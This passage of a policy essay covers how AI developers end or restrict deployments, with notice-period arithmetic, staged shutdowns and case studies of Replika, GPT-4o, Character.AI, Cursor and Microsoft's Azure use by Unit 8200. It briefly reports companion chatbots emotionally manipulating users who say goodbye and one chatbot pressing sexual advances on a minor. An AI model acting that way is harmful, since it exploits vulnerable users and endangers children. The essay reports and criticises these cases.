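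Customers' objections are harder to handle. Stopping the service before hearing them can cause an outage for a customer that did nothing wrong, but keeping it running until every appeal is settled gives customers a reason to appeal just to gain time. Giving customers a fixed week to object, and having someone who didn't make the original decision respond, would catch obvious mistakes, such as confusing a firm that transcribes meetings with one that scores its staff.

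For the reseller's end users, notice starts only when they hear about it. If the developer gives 60 days and the reseller takes 45 to pass the message on, a hospital that bought through the reseller has 15 days left.

### What waiting costs

The harm continues during the notice period. Notice can also make it worse, because a customer that knows the end date may use the service more while it can. The call centre could run years of archived calls through the model and keep the scores. A customer that wants to build its own model could collect as many outputs as possible to train it on. A customer that is deliberately abusing people could use the time to hide the evidence, which is a reason to give much less notice in an enforcement case than in a core case.

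### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how these considerations pull against each other. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that continuing the use causes *h* units of harm a day, and that ending it without notice would cause *D* units of disruption. Notice reduces the disruption, quickly at first and then more slowly. The time constant *τ* (the Greek letter tau) measures how slowly. After τ days, about 37% of the disruption remains, and after another τ days, 37% of that. If the developer gives *T* days' notice, the total harm is:

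hT + D·exp(−T/τ)

The first term grows with every day of notice and the second shrinks. An extra day is worthwhile as long as it prevents more disruption than the harm it allows. The two are equal, and the total is lowest, at:

T = τ·ln(D/(hτ))

If hτ is larger than D, even the first day of notice does more harm than good, and the developer should stop at once.

If D = 600, τ = 60 days and h = 2, then D/(hτ) is 600/120, or 5. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the best notice period is about 1.61 × 60 days, or 97 days.

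| Notice | Harm from continuing | Remaining disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 30 days | 60 | 364 | 424 |
| 97 days | 194 | 119 | 313 |
| 180 days | 360 | 30 | 390 |
| 365 days | 730 | 1 | 731 |

A full year's notice is worse here than none. The developer doesn't need to find the exact optimum, since any notice period from 60 to 140 days gives a total within 10% of the lowest.

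If the use is ten times as harmful, with h = 20, then hτ is 1,200, which is more than 600, so the developer should end the use immediately. A rush before the deadline also shortens the best notice period, but by less. If the developer expects notice to double the harmful use, so that h is 4 instead of 2, the best period falls from 97 days to 55.

Helping the customer move can benefit both the customer and the people whom the use harms. If the developer's engineers can halve τ to 30 days, the best notice period falls to 69 days and the total harm falls from 313 to 198. The customer is better off despite getting less notice.

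The smooth curve doesn't fit customers who can't use a partly finished replacement. For them, some notice but not enough is worse than none. Suppose a hospital's replacement for a safety check takes 120 days to test and is useless until then. With h = 2 and D = 600, the total harm is 600 if the developer stops at once, 240 if it waits 120 days, and 780 if it stops after 90 days. Stopping after 90 days is worst because clinicians put up with another three months of monitoring and patients still bear the whole disruption.

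### What the sum hides

The model adds up harms that fall on different people, so a total of 313 doesn't show who suffers them. At the call centre, continuing the deployment harms the staff, while the employer bears most of the disruption from ending it.

A partial remedy is to exclude from D whatever money can repair. Once the developer has compensated the call centre, little disruption remains, and the case for a long notice period mostly disappears. The hospital's D stays high because most of it is danger to patients, which money can't repair.

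A more serious problem is that the model can justify almost any harm if the customer relies on the service enough. With h = 20, the recommended notice was zero. But when a government department is doing the same harm and its reliance on the service raises D to 60,000, the recommended notice becomes 235 days. If the harm consists of tracking dissidents whom the police then jail, the department's dependence on the tool is no reason to let the tracking continue for eight months.

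Many people would say that such violations don't belong in the sum, because no amount of administrative convenience can outweigh them. This is persuasive when stopping would mainly cause inconvenience or expense, but less helpful when it would also endanger lives, as it might if the department uses the same system to send ambulances. The developer should then try to separate the two uses, stopping the tracking immediately and giving notice only for the ambulances. If it cannot separate them, it has to choose between grave harms, and a formula with made-up units won't make that choice easier.

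### What developers have given

Actual notice periods range from less than a week to more than six months.

| Decision | Type of case | Announced | End date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops supplying Cursor | Commercial, with distrust of the new owner as the stated reason | 28 August 2026 | 12 November 2026, later extended | 76 days |
| Anthropic bars companies controlled from unsupported regions | Core | 5 September 2025 | None given for existing customers | No stated period |
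| Anthropic cuts most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude | Commercial | June 2025 | June 2025 | Under 5 days, according to Windsurf |
| Anthropic retires Claude Opus 3 | Commercial | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
| OpenAI retires the GPT-4.5 preview from its API | Commercial | 14 April 2025 | 14 July 2025 | 91 days |
| OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Commercial | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |

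The longest notice periods in the table are for retiring old models, for which developers also set minimum periods. In 2025 Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, while Google allowed itself as little as two weeks for preview versions of Gemini. Generous notice has little downside in these cases because an outdated model usually does little harm by running for another month. Customers can also replace it fairly easily, since the developer normally offers a newer model that they can test through the same API.

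When a developer bans a customer's use, the customer must find another supplier or a different way of working, which usually takes longer than switching to the developer's next model. A 60-day retirement period may therefore be too short for a blameless customer in a core case. For comparison, the Pentagon allowed itself six months to phase out Claude in 2026.

#### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic already barred customers in China and some other countries, but a Chinese company could still get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by excluding any organisation controlled by companies from the barred countries, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation that such companies own by more than 50%. Anthropic argued that governments could force these companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that the companies could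 use Claude's outputs to improve rival models.

The rule covered customers that posed very different risks. A Singapore retailer with a Chinese parent might have used Claude only to answer emails about late parcels. Giving that retailer a month's notice would have done little harm, but an AI laboratory could have used the month to collect outputs for training. Although the developer can't always tell these customers apart, it could have given them all a short notice period with usage capped at its previous level. That would have let the retailer keep answering its emails while making it much harder for a laboratory to collect large numbers of outputs before losing access.

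#### Cursor

SpaceX completed its purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said this was the most notice its contract allowed, because it had only a limited time to cancel after a change of control. A supplier with such a clause has to decide early. If OpenAI had waited a year to see how the new owner behaved, it would probably have lost the right to cancel on these grounds.

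Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any terms. OpenAI objected to the earlier conduct of X and xAI, two Elon Musk companies that are now part of SpaceX. Cursor's developers were therefore in much the same position as customers in a core case.

The disruption looked modest for Cursor as a whole. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of user traffic, according to Digital Matters. Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Developers could also keep using OpenAI's models there by paying for their own API access. However, Truell had reason to play down the loss, and a team that had built its work around one of those models could face far more disruption than the 5% average suggests.

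OpenAI never carried out the shutoff. It extended the deadline when 12 November arrived, then announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained its newest ones, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections around the use of its models and their outputs.

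This is partly a success for long notice. *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (The Star, 2026) reports that Truell said in August that the two companies were talking. The notice period gave them time to reach terms while developers kept working. If the new protections are good, OpenAI addressed its original concern without hurting anyone who relied on the service.

But the next customer that gets a shutoff date from OpenAI may reasonably wait for an extension instead of preparing, and teams that spent the autumn moving away from OpenAI's models did so for nothing. OpenAI's motive is also harder to judge because it sells a rival coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning model access into a competitive tool. Customers deciding whether to rebuild a product can't rely much on a deadline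 that might be a bargaining position.

Windsurf, another coding tool, had much less time. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company. Windsurf's users lost that access because of a purchase that then fell through, and with two months' notice they might not have lost it.

### Closing in stages

A developer can reduce the use in four stages instead of switching everything off on the last day.

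1. *No new customers.* The developer closes the service to newcomers on the day of the announcement, as Microsoft did with its face-analysis features. This costs existing customers nothing.
2. *No new uses.* Existing customers keep what they have but can't expand it, and nobody gets a newer model for the forbidden purpose. OpenAI's original plan for Cursor included a version of this, since existing models would stay until November but future ones would not arrive.
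3. *Caps.* The developer limits how much each customer can use the service and lowers the limit on set dates. The chatbot company Character.AI did this in 2025, when it restricted under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day before ending it.
4. *Closure.* The forbidden use stops, while customers can still export data and reach someone who can answer questions.

Reducing use in stages can lower the harm done during a notice period. In the first example above, 97 days at two units a day came to 194 units. If the customer instead continues at the full level for 30 days, at half for the next 30, and at a quarter for the last 37, the harm falls to about 109 units. The disruption need not rise much if the customer gives up its least important uses first.

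Caps also reveal problems while there is still time to fix them. A company may not discover that a forgotten program depends on the model until requests start to fail. Some software companies go further and find such programs by switching an old service off for an hour on a date announced in advance. A hospital should do this only with extra staff on hand.

But the caps have to fit the harm. If the call centre may score only half of its calls, it could still score every employee and base every bonus on those scores. A better cap would first stop supervisors from seeing individual scores, and then stop the scoring. Severe abuses should not be phased out in stages, because it would be grotesque to let a police force keep tracking a limited number of dissidents each week.

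### Extensions for critical users

Some customers will not be ready by the deadline, and a few will have good reasons. A hospital's replacement system, for example, may fail its tests in the last week. Cutting the hospital off anyway would punish its patients for a delay they didn't cause.

The developer should grant extensions for particular functions, not for whole organisations. A hospital's fatigue check may qualify, but its parking chatbot doesn't. A small firm that routes emergency calls may have a stronger claim than a famous hospital group. It helps to identify these functions before announcing the deadline, because afterwards every customer has a reason to describe its use as critical.

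The main danger is that extensions never end. Suppose a customer with D = 600 gets 97 days' notice under the model and does nothing. On the last day its disruption is still 600, so the same calculation gives another 97 days, and then another. Each extension looks sensible on its own, but together they become a permanent exemption. A customer that expects this has little reason to spend money on a replacement.

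A developer can't solve this just by promising to be firm, because everyone knows that it won't want to endanger patients when the day comes. It can make delay unattractive to the customer without making it dangerous to patients:

- The extension ends on a fixed date unless the hospital shows progress, such as a signed contract with a new supplier or results from a trial.
- It covers less each time. The "distressed" readout goes first, and the exhaustion check continues only on the wards that have no alternative.
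- Someone outside the sales team approves it, since sales staff gain from keeping the account.
- The hospital prepares a fallback that doesn't need the model, such as shorter night shifts or a senior colleague who checks on surgeons before they operate.

The customer's fallback matters most. It may be expensive and less convenient than the software, but once it works, the developer can end the service on schedule without putting patients at risk. Until then, the developer should tell the clinicians whom the tool monitors how much longer it will run, because they bear the burden of the delay.

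## What is owed to people who depend on the system?

Developers give notice to their customers, but ending a service can also hurt people who have never dealt with the developer. A hospital's patients, for example, may not know that software checks their surgeons for exhaustion. Users of a consumer app have an agreement with the company, but it usually promises them very little.

| Dependants | What they could lose | Why ordinary notice may not help them |
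|---|---|---|
| Patients | A safety check on the people who treat them | They don't know the system exists |
| Workers who use the system | A tool they need for their job | Their employer gets the notice and may not pass it on |
| Small firms built on a model | Their product and their income | They may be unable to afford to rebuild in time |
| Users of another company's app | A service they rely on every day | Only the app's maker knows who they are |
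| People attached to a companion chatbot | Comfort, or what feels like a relationship | They know the date, but a replacement may not feel the same |

People may also depend on a system in ways its developer never intended. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) warns that some people treat general-purpose chatbots as therapists.

The call centre's staff don't depend on the scoring tool, but the hospital's clinicians partly depend on theirs because it sends them home when they are too tired to work safely, even though it also intrudes on their privacy.

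Most of the research concerns people attached to companion chatbots, who often describe their losses in public. But a patient injured because a safety check had disappeared might never learn the cause. The amount of evidence about a group is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

### Replika and Soulmate

Replika is a chatbot that plays a friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. For users outside Italy, this was close to a core case, since the order did not cover them and many had paid for the feature.

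Replika companions that had flirted with users one day replied "let's change the subject" the next. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February go back to the earlier version.

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the removal to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. They found no similar shift in mood in the same period of 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal itself probably upset people.

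Their evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%). When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, though in nearly all of those the users blamed changes in Replika.

The same team asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored an average of 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The average for a cold companion fell to 39 when users could switch back to the old version. This supports Luka's decision to restore the feature, although people may misjudge how they would feel about a real loss.

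But some users had never wanted sexual content. *AI-induced sexual harassment*, a 2025 study of Replika reviews, quotes a user who downloaded the app to discuss personal problems with the chatbot, which then suggested sending "sexy pictures". Removing the feature protected such users while taking a partner away from others. The sign-up date was also a poor way to decide who got the feature back. Someone who joined on 31 January qualified after three days on the app, and the date doesn't indicate a user's age, which was the regulator's concern.

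Another companion app, Soulmate, closed altogether later in 2023. For *Deletion, departure, death*, Banks (2024) collected written answers from 58 users shortly before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death, and most coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. Some were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

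*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions. People who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to repair their companion, while those who considered it final were more likely to reflect on the loss and move on. People may find comfort in having an option to switch back, but a vague hope of getting one can keep them from moving on. A developer should therefore say plainly whether the old version will return.

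### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it again on 13 February 2026. Both removals were commercial decisions, but they had a safety element because OpenAI had also presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to foster unhealthy emotional reliance.

The first removal started a protest under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Rights came up in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that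 many people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the change itself.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest through both withdrawals of GPT-4o and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or the relationship and 28% cited the lack of an adequate replacement. Posting peaked around the second withdrawal, so six more months of access had not ended the protest.

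OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered more warmth and ways to customise their style. These are reasonable grounds for retiring a model, but the short notice is harder to defend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice" (TechBriefly, *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month*, 2026), but individual users got 15 days. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o for another seven weeks inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

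Organisations need time to test a replacement, but so do people who rely on a model for emotional support. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users more notice. In May 2026 it announced 90 days for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5, according to its *Model release notes*.

### What these samples can show

These studies show that some people grieve when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, and what they miss about it. They can't show how common such grief is, because the samples consist of people who chose to post or answer. The accounts in Wu's sample averaged almost ten posts each. Users who didn't mind switching to GPT-5 would not appear in that sample, and neither would those who were too depressed to write. Lai also warns that people may exaggerate their feelings for a public audience.

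The studies also do not compare the pain of losing a companion with the harm of keeping it. Someone who grieves for a month might be better off a year later, but the studies did not track users' health over time.

The developer is in a much better position to find out how the change affects people who depend on the service. It can see how heavily they use it, and it can survey a random sample of them, including people who never post about it, before and after the change.

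### Character.AI and its teenage users

On Character.AI, people chat with characters that other users have created. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would first limit these users to two hours of chat a day and then lower the limit over the following weeks.

The company acted after lawsuits, questions from regulators and the deaths of two teenage users. One was a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* recounts that he became despondent when his mother took away his phone because he had misbehaved at school. She later saw his despondency as a mix of withdrawal and grief.

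This example closely matches the core case, because the company had allowed teenagers to use the service and then adopted a rule against it. Unusually, the people who depended on the service were also the people the rule protected. Both continuing the chats and ending them suddenly could endanger the same teenager.

Character.AI did more to prepare its users than Luka had. It consulted teenagers through the non-profit ConnectSafely about how to communicate the ban and gave users time to download their chats, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025). It also apologised and arranged for the support organisations Koko and ThroughLine to help those at risk. Even so, one teenager wrote about crying for days.

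Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the ban but warned that losing a companion too quickly could lead to self-harm or suicide. She asked the California Department of Public Health to alert parents. Its *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) appeared on 24 November, one day before the cutoff. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that assesses technology for families, told KQED that the company should have reduced access more gradually and done more to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians. He also wanted it to teach parents how to recognise dependence.

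Character.AI's 27-day wind-down may have been too long for a teenager whose chats were encouraging self-harm, but too short for one who talked to a character every night because nobody else was there. The company could have ended romantic and sexual role-play on the first day and reduced other chats more slowly. Some teenagers quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, wanted a similar distinction, objecting that age limits removed comfort and creative writing along with sexual content. One said an app had helped them manage their mental health.

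Another user in that study described a chatbot that continued its sexual advances after the user said they were underage. If a company can't reliably separate harmful chats from harmless ones, a ban on all open-ended chat is easier to justify.

A ban also works only if the company can identify minors. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, reports that minors could easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, some still gain access. A 15-year-old who poses as an adult avoids the ban and may also miss the support meant for teenagers.

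### Does creating dependence create duties?

The argument that a developer owes something to people who depend on its system is based on the developer's actions rather than a contract. The developer invites people to rely on the system, profits when they do, and can foresee that some will find it hard to stop. It also decides when and how the service ends, so it should share the burden of ending it safely. Similarly, a doctor may stop treating a patient, but should first help the patient find other care.

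The argument is strongest when the product being sold is emotional attachment. The blog post *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023) describes emotional investment as the core of what Replika offered, not "off-label use". Companion apps can also make it hard to leave. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) describes research in which many companion apps answered users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, and users sometimes engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye.

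The duty is weaker when the developer did less to create the dependence. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, but after August 2025 it knew that some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. A developer whose API customer secretly turned a model into a companion could not have prepared that customer's users in the same way.

One objection is that users accepted terms that allow the company to change the service, though patients accepted no such terms. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, has said that the app clearly labels its chats as role-play and entertainment, Futurism reports. An honest warning matters because an adult who understands that a companion may vanish has chosen to take that risk. But a label is weak evidence that a 13-year-old understood the risk, especially when the character professes love.

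The objection that some dependence is itself the harm is harder to answer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A large protest could then be a sign of how much harm the model was doing as well as how much people valued it. Such harm is a good reason to end an unhealthy companion service, but it doesn't justify ending it carelessly. Doctors often taper a sedative even when the patient would be better off without it.

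The objection does affect what help is appropriate. An adult who loses a harmless companion might reasonably want to recreate it elsewhere, as many Soulmate users did. But giving a teenager a ready-made copy could help them continue the same relationship on an app with weaker safeguards. A transcript preserves the memories with less of that risk, though a determined teenager could still use it to rebuild the character.

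*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that Replika should have told users it was designed to produce attachment, supported them before altering a companion's personality, and watched for dependence among vulnerable users. These proposals are reasonable. The paper also calls for limits on changing a companion without the user's consent. Those limits would be dangerous if they applied to safety rules, because the people most attached to a harmful companion would probably be the least willing to consent.

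Companies and customers can also use dependants as an excuse never to end a deployment, and a customer can create more dependants on purpose. For example, a government could connect a tool for tracking dissidents to its pension system, then warn that switching the tool off would leave old people without money. The developer has a duty to protect the pensioners, but that doesn't require it to keep serving the government. Anyone who asks for a delay on behalf of dependants should say who those dependants are, what would make them safe, and by what date.

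### What the developer should do

The developer should find out who depends on the service before it sets an end date, so that it doesn't plan too late, as happened in Myanmar and Bangladesh. It can ask what would happen in the first day, week and month without the system. The hospital's patients would be in danger from the first day. Loneliness may get worse over several weeks, so a company that provides an AI companion also needs to follow up with users after the cutoff.

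Next, the developer should consult the people affected about how the service will end, without giving them a veto over whether it ends. For example, Character.AI could have asked teenagers and clinicians how quickly to lower the daily limit. The hospital can't consult every future patient, but a patients' group and the clinicians on the night shift could point out risks that its managers missed.

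People who depend on the system also need a copy of what they have created, in a format that other software can read. For someone who uses a companion chatbot, this mainly means old conversations. A small firm needs its instructions to the model and the examples it uses to test answers, to help it judge a replacement. The export should remain available for some months after the service ends, because a grieving user may not want to open it straight away.

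A replacement has to do what people used the old system for. Chinese companies faced this problem in July 2026, when new rules banned services that induce emotional dependence. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba's Qwen ended its companion feature immediately, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Users doubted that the characters would be the same after the move. The companies were responding to a legal ban rather than a voluntary commitment, but the case shows that a transfer option may not be an adequate replacement. A transfer may also preserve the dependence that the rule was supposed to end. Sometimes the best alternative is a person, such as a counsellor for a lonely teenager.

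Crisis support should start before the cutoff and continue for several weeks afterwards, the period Halpern worried about. The developer should warn public health services early enough for them to prepare. It could offer help inside the app to everyone losing access, so that it doesn't have to search private conversations for signs of distress.

Exceptions should depend on need. Luka based exceptions on when an account was opened and OpenAI on the type of subscription, but neither criterion identifies who would be hurt. A need-based exception, like the one for the hospital's exhaustion check, would seldom let someone keep a companion that endangers them, though they may need a slower reduction and closer support.

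People need a way to get a remedy when preparations fail. A company that removes a central feature should refund part of the price of subscriptions such as Replika's lifetime plan, which sold for about $300. If an age check misclassifies an adult as a child, the adult should be able to appeal to a human. A company whose design encouraged users to become attached to the system should also help pay for counselling for those who need it.

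Some mistakes appear only after the shutdown, and the developer can't easily reverse them if it has deleted the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that its models have become closely integrated into users' lives and that retiring them has downsides. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their own retirement, partly out of concern for their possible welfare. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

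Keeping the weights makes a retirement reversible, although it does not give users continued access. If a hospital discovered in the second week that its new system was failing to detect exhausted surgeons, the developer could bring back the old system while the hospital fixed the problem.

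## When is it better to stay and press the customer to change?

If a developer stops serving the call centre that scores its workers' emotions, the call centre may buy the same scores elsewhere, and its staff will be no better off. A developer that stays might persuade the call centre to stop the scoring altogether. This argument from leverage holds only if all four of its premises do.

1. *The developer can influence the customer.* The test is whether the customer would lose something it values more than the forbidden use. The call centre may well give up staff scores to keep the call transcription its business runs on. The premise fails if the harmful use is the customer's main purpose, as it would be for a security agency that bought a model to track dissidents.
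2. *Staying preserves that influence.* The developer should ask whether pressure would still work after a suspension. It may work better, because the customer wants the service back. OpenAI and Cursor, for example, reached new terms after OpenAI had announced that it would leave. The premise is more plausible if the customer would move elsewhere at once and never return.
3. *The customer will probably change within a set time.* Good evidence would be a step that costs the customer something, such as signing a contract amendment or removing the scores from supervisors' screens. Agreeing to another meeting costs nothing. If the date passes without such a step, the premise has failed.
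4. *The harm in the meantime is tolerable.* This depends largely on whether anyone can repair it. An employer can repay a lost bonus, but nobody can give back a year in prison. The developer should ask the people who bear the harm, or their representatives, because it is easy to tolerate harm to someone else.

Even if all four hold, a developer that is itself contributing to the harm can stay only to provide other services.

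### Why the customer must believe the developer could leave

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is mainly about how customers and members of declining organisations choose between leaving (*exit*) and protesting to change things (*voice*). Hirschman explained that protest works better when the protester might leave, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they could lose. But people who can leave very easily may not bother to protest, so he thought that some *loyalty* helps by giving them a reason to try voice first.

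The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, even though it is the seller. If it promises never to abandon a customer, the customer can ignore its objections. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that Google and Amazon agreed in a contract not to suspend or revoke Israel's access to their cloud technology, even if Israel broke their terms of use. The companies can still object to how Israel uses the technology, but both sides know that the companies have given up their strongest response.

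Hirschman also described how staying can become a habit. Some American officials who opposed the Vietnam War remained in government to argue against it. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. As things got worse, the officials could more easily convince themselves that they had to stay to prevent something even worse. A developer's policy staff could end up in the same position after two years of quarterly meetings with a customer that has changed nothing. They can guard against this by deciding before the talks begin what would make the company leave.

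### What gives an AI supplier leverage

| What the supplier provides | Why it gives leverage | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The supplier can switch off a use without the customer's help | Copies on the customer's own servers keep working |
| Updates | The system becomes outdated or insecure without them | The customer may manage for months with an old version |
| Technical support | The customer may need the supplier's engineers to run or extend the system | The engineers may sympathise with the customer |
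| Monitoring | The supplier can check whether the customer has kept its promises | Privacy terms may prevent the supplier from seeing the use |
| Scarce capability | The customer can't get equally good results elsewhere | Rivals catch up |

Hosting is usually the strongest of these because it works immediately. Monitoring doesn't itself put pressure on the customer, but the developer needs it to tell whether pressure has worked. Privacy terms that block monitoring have a good purpose, since a hospital could hardly send patients' records to a company that might read them. A developer that can't look at the content could instead ask the customer to let in an independent auditor.

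Customers have leverage too, as the Pentagon showed when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### Would a worse supplier step in?

The most common argument against leaving is that another company will take over the work. The strongest version is that the new supplier will have fewer safeguards and no wish to press the customer, so the people being harmed will end up worse off.

In his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else will do the job if you refuse. His examples include a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it, and British arms sales to South Africa. If the excuse justifies these, it also seems to justify working as a hired killer or a torturer, since somebody will always accept those jobs.

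Glover nevertheless takes the argument seriously. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on the paper, summarises his view that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. He also rejects the reply "what if everyone did that?" because a full description of the scientist's choice includes someone equally qualified who is ready to take the job, and the question then leads back to the same answer. Glover's main reply is that refusing usually has effects that the excuse leaves out. The scientist could do useful research instead, might influence colleagues, and could campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite.

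These effects depend on who refuses. Glover concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers might have little reason to decline, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a lot. A leading AI developer is closer to Russell's position, because customers, employees and rivals notice what it does.

There are four main replies to the claim that a worse supplier will step in.

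A company is responsible for its own part in a harm, even if the harm would happen anyway. Glover discusses a version of this idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle after the Russian novelist who said that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that a person can care too much about avoiding personal wrongdoing and let others suffer as a result. His objection is strong when staying would protect someone, but weaker when the developer stays, earns money and changes nothing. A rival's willingness to do the work also doesn't release the developer from its own commitment.

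Several suppliers can share complicity. Glover imagines 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits eat all the villagers' lunches, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A surveillance system can likewise depend on one company for storage, another for translation and another for analysis. Supplying only a small part does not excuse any of them.

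*Delay.* Replacing a supplier takes time, and the harm may stop or shrink while the customer does it.

If the developer leaves, the customer's new supplier may charge more or offer a worse product, so the customer may drop the parts of the harmful use that it values least.

*Industry norms.* One company's refusal can make it easier for the next to refuse. Glover calls such effects *spirals* and compares them to a run on a currency, in which each sale reduces confidence and leads to more sales. He warns that nobody can predict where a spiral will start, so a developer shouldn't count on one.

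This example uses invented numbers to show how delay affects the choice. Suppose the call centre's scoring does one unit of harm a day, a replacement would do 0.8 units a day, and the developer has a 50% chance of persuading the call centre to stop for good. If persuasion fails, the developer leaves. The table gives the expected harm over a year.

| Time the call centre needs to replace the developer | Leave today | Press for 90 days | Press for 7 days |
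|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 244 | 176 | 126 |
| 270 days | 76 | 92 | 42 |

If the call centre can replace the developer in 60 days, spending 90 days pressing it to change is better than leaving, as long as the chance of success is above about 10%. But 50% is probably too optimistic, because the easy replacement that makes leaving ineffective also gives the call centre less reason to fear a threat to leave.

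If the customer would need 270 days to replace the service, leaving today is better than pressing for change for 90 days. Pressing for a week is better still if it works as well as pressing for 90 days, and a customer facing nine months without the service has good reason to answer within a week. Strong leverage therefore justifies staying only until a short deadline.

A developer might defend staying by arguing both that the customer needs it and that the customer could replace it next week. These claims are hard to reconcile. Both can be true if the customer could switch suppliers but would find it cheaper to make the changes the developer wants. The developer should then be able to estimate what switching and complying would each cost the customer.

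### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's withdrawal of some services from the Israeli military is a well-documented test of these arguments. Microsoft was enforcing an existing rule, since its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians.

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure (Davies and Abraham, 2025, excerpted as *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in late 2021 and supported a plan to give it a separate, customised area of Azure. The unit then built a system that recorded millions of mobile calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) cites reports that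 Israeli authorities used the recordings to find bombing targets in Gaza and to blackmail or detain people in the West Bank. Microsoft says Nadella didn't know that the unit was storing intercepted calls.

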